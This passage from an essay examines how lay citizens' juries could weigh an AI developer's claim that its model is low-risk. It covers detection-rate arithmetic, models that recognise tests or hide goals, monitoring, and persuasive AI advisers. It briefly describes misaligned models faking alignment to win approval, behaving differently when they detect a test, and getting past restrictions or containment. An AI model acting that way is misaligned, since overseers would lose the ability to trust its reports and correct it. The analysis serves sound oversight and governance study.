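The starting figure matters just as much, and witnesses are least able to support it, because nobody has built 1,000 advanced models and later found out which were misaligned. If the critic thinks that 30% are, a model that passes still has an 8.3% chance of being misaligned when no model recognises the test, and a 21.3% chance when half of the misaligned models it would otherwise catch do. The 80% detection rate is also uncertain. Researchers can estimate it by planting faults in models, as Anthropic did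 in its audit exercise, but a fault that arises by accident may be harder to find.

Jurors can't settle any of these numbers, but like the Danish panel, they can find out which assumption the witnesses disagree about and how much the answer depends on it. For example, they may learn that the developer and the critic agree about the test's accuracy and disagree only about how common misalignment is.

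The developer's third step, about monitoring, is easier for jurors to understand because it resembles ordinary security. They can ask what the monitoring covers, who responds to an alarm at night, and whether anyone has paid a skilled team to get past it. OpenAI's failure to contain its agents in 2026 would give jurors a good reason to press for details.

The jury could then report its vote on each question separately. It might find by 20 votes to 4 that the tests don't show how the model behaves when it detects no signs of a test, and by 17 to 7 that the evaluator was independent enough to trust. It might still vote 13 to 11 for a limited release, because the monitoring looks strong and the model can't do much damage. A more cautious reader who trusted the jury's findings could accept the first two and still oppose the release.

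### AI as an adviser or witness

A safety report can run to hundreds of pages, so jurors might want an AI system to explain it. Some witnesses will probably use AI to prepare, and a convener might question the model under review. These uses could help, but they would also expose the panel to very persuasive systems. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

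Jurors may be harder to persuade than people in a debate or people asked for donations, because they have days to think, hear from the other side and talk to each other. But the result undermines one of Goldman's signs of expertise, the ability to answer every objection. A language model can produce a fluent answer to any objection within seconds, whether or not the answer is correct, so jurors would learn almost nothing from the fact that an AI adviser always had a reply.

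The model under review would be an especially poor witness to its own alignment. An aligned model and a misaligned one seeking approval would both say they were aligned, so the answer shouldn't change anyone's mind. The jury could still learn something by watching an evaluator test the model, since its behaviour might reveal more than its statements about itself.

An AI adviser built by another company has no direct stake in this developer's rating, but its maker may benefit if the public trusts AI in general or if a competitor's release runs into trouble. Using several advisers from different companies helps only if they don't share weaknesses. Five advisers trained on similar data may be closer to one independent source than to five.

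*Deliberative Muscles & AI*, by Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), offers a useful way to decide which tools to allow, by distinguishing tools that strengthen members' abilities from tools that replace them. On this account, AI replaces members' reasoning when it presents ready-made conclusions, weighs competing views for them or decides by itself what they don't know. It supports their reasoning when it turns a dense briefing into a podcast or video, or sorts the questions they have written for experts.

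Sorting questions is riskier than Chwalisz and colleagues suggest, at least for a panel testing a company's claims. A tool that merges similar questions could turn "Did you train the model on these tests?" into a general question about training that a witness could answer without admitting anything. With 24 jurors, a facilitator and two volunteers could sort the questions by hand in an hour.

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, welcomes AI tools that could include tens of thousands of people in a discussion, but warns that automatic summaries tend to drop uncommon views and make people sound more united than they are. He adds that there is no international standard for checking such tools. A small jury has little to gain from automatic summaries of its own discussions, and it could lose the objection that mattered most. Weinberg also points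 out that if a tool adapts its explanations to each person, people in the same discussion may work from different facts. Jurors should therefore all see the same explanations.

AI is most useful to a panel when jurors can check its work. An assistant could find every page of a safety report that mentions the model suspecting a test, or translate a technical paragraph into plain language beside the original. Jurors can find its mistakes by opening the page. Chwalisz and colleagues also suggest having AI flag a strong objection that the group has not addressed as it nears consensus, which could help when jurors are tired on the last evening. The organisers should keep a public record of jurors' questions to any such system and its answers, and let the developer and the critic challenge the answers.

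### What the panel could judge, and how to narrow the gap

The table divides the developer's claim into parts that a well-organised panel could judge and parts that it would have to take on trust.

| Part of the claim | What members could judge | What they would take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" has a clear meaning | Nearly all of it | Little |
| The conclusion follows from the reported results | Most of it, with help from a critic | That the report leaves out nothing important |
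| The tests resembled real use | Whether the experts agree, and why not | How much any difference matters |
| The reported results are accurate | Whether someone independent checked them | The checker's skill and honesty |
| The model has no hidden goal | Whether the methods could have found one | Nearly everything else |
| Monitoring would catch misbehaviour | Whether anyone has seriously tried to get past it | The results of those attempts |
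| The remaining risk is acceptable | All of it, given an estimate of the risk | The estimate |

The most useful change would be to give the critic the same access as the evaluator, under a duty of confidentiality, so that members would have to take less on trust. If a critic who had read the logs still couldn't rebut the developer, the jury would have a good reason to believe the developer. Companies would resist this, and some critics would refuse because they couldn't speak freely afterwards. The convener could instead let critics nominate a specialist they trust and the company accepts.

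The convener should also pay for at least two evaluations that don't share data or methods. The calculation with five witnesses shows why this would be more useful than inviting several extra experts to comment on the developer's results. One team might test the model's behaviour in situations the team had designed, while another examined the model's internal workings. Both could still miss the same hidden goal, but they would be less likely to make the same mistake than two experts who had read the same report.

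Witnesses who disagree could make forecasts that jurors can check later. Before the jury votes, the developer, the evaluators and the critic would each write down what they expect in the six months after release, such as how many times the model will get past a restriction. The jury would meet again for a day to compare the forecasts with what happened. This wouldn't help with the first decision, but the next jury would have something like the track record that Goldman recommends. Forecasts about rare disasters would remain almost impossible to score.

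Researchers could also test how good lay panels are at this task. They could train two models, plant a hidden objective in one, and have several juries hear evidence about both without knowing which was which. Some juries would hear only from the developer, and others would also hear from an independent evaluator. If juries identified the model with the hidden objective 55% of the time after hearing only the developer and 80% of the time after hearing both, conveners would know that the evaluator was worth paying for. If juries did no better than chance in either case, nobody should ask them to judge such evidence. Success would still not prove that juries could detect a fault that arose by accident.

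Better access and more evaluators can't give a panel everything it needs to judge an alignment claim, because the specialists don't know everything either. If no available test can distinguish an aligned model from a misaligned one that recognises every test, a panel can't either. Its members could report that nobody has shown the model to be aligned, and then decide whether they would still accept its release.
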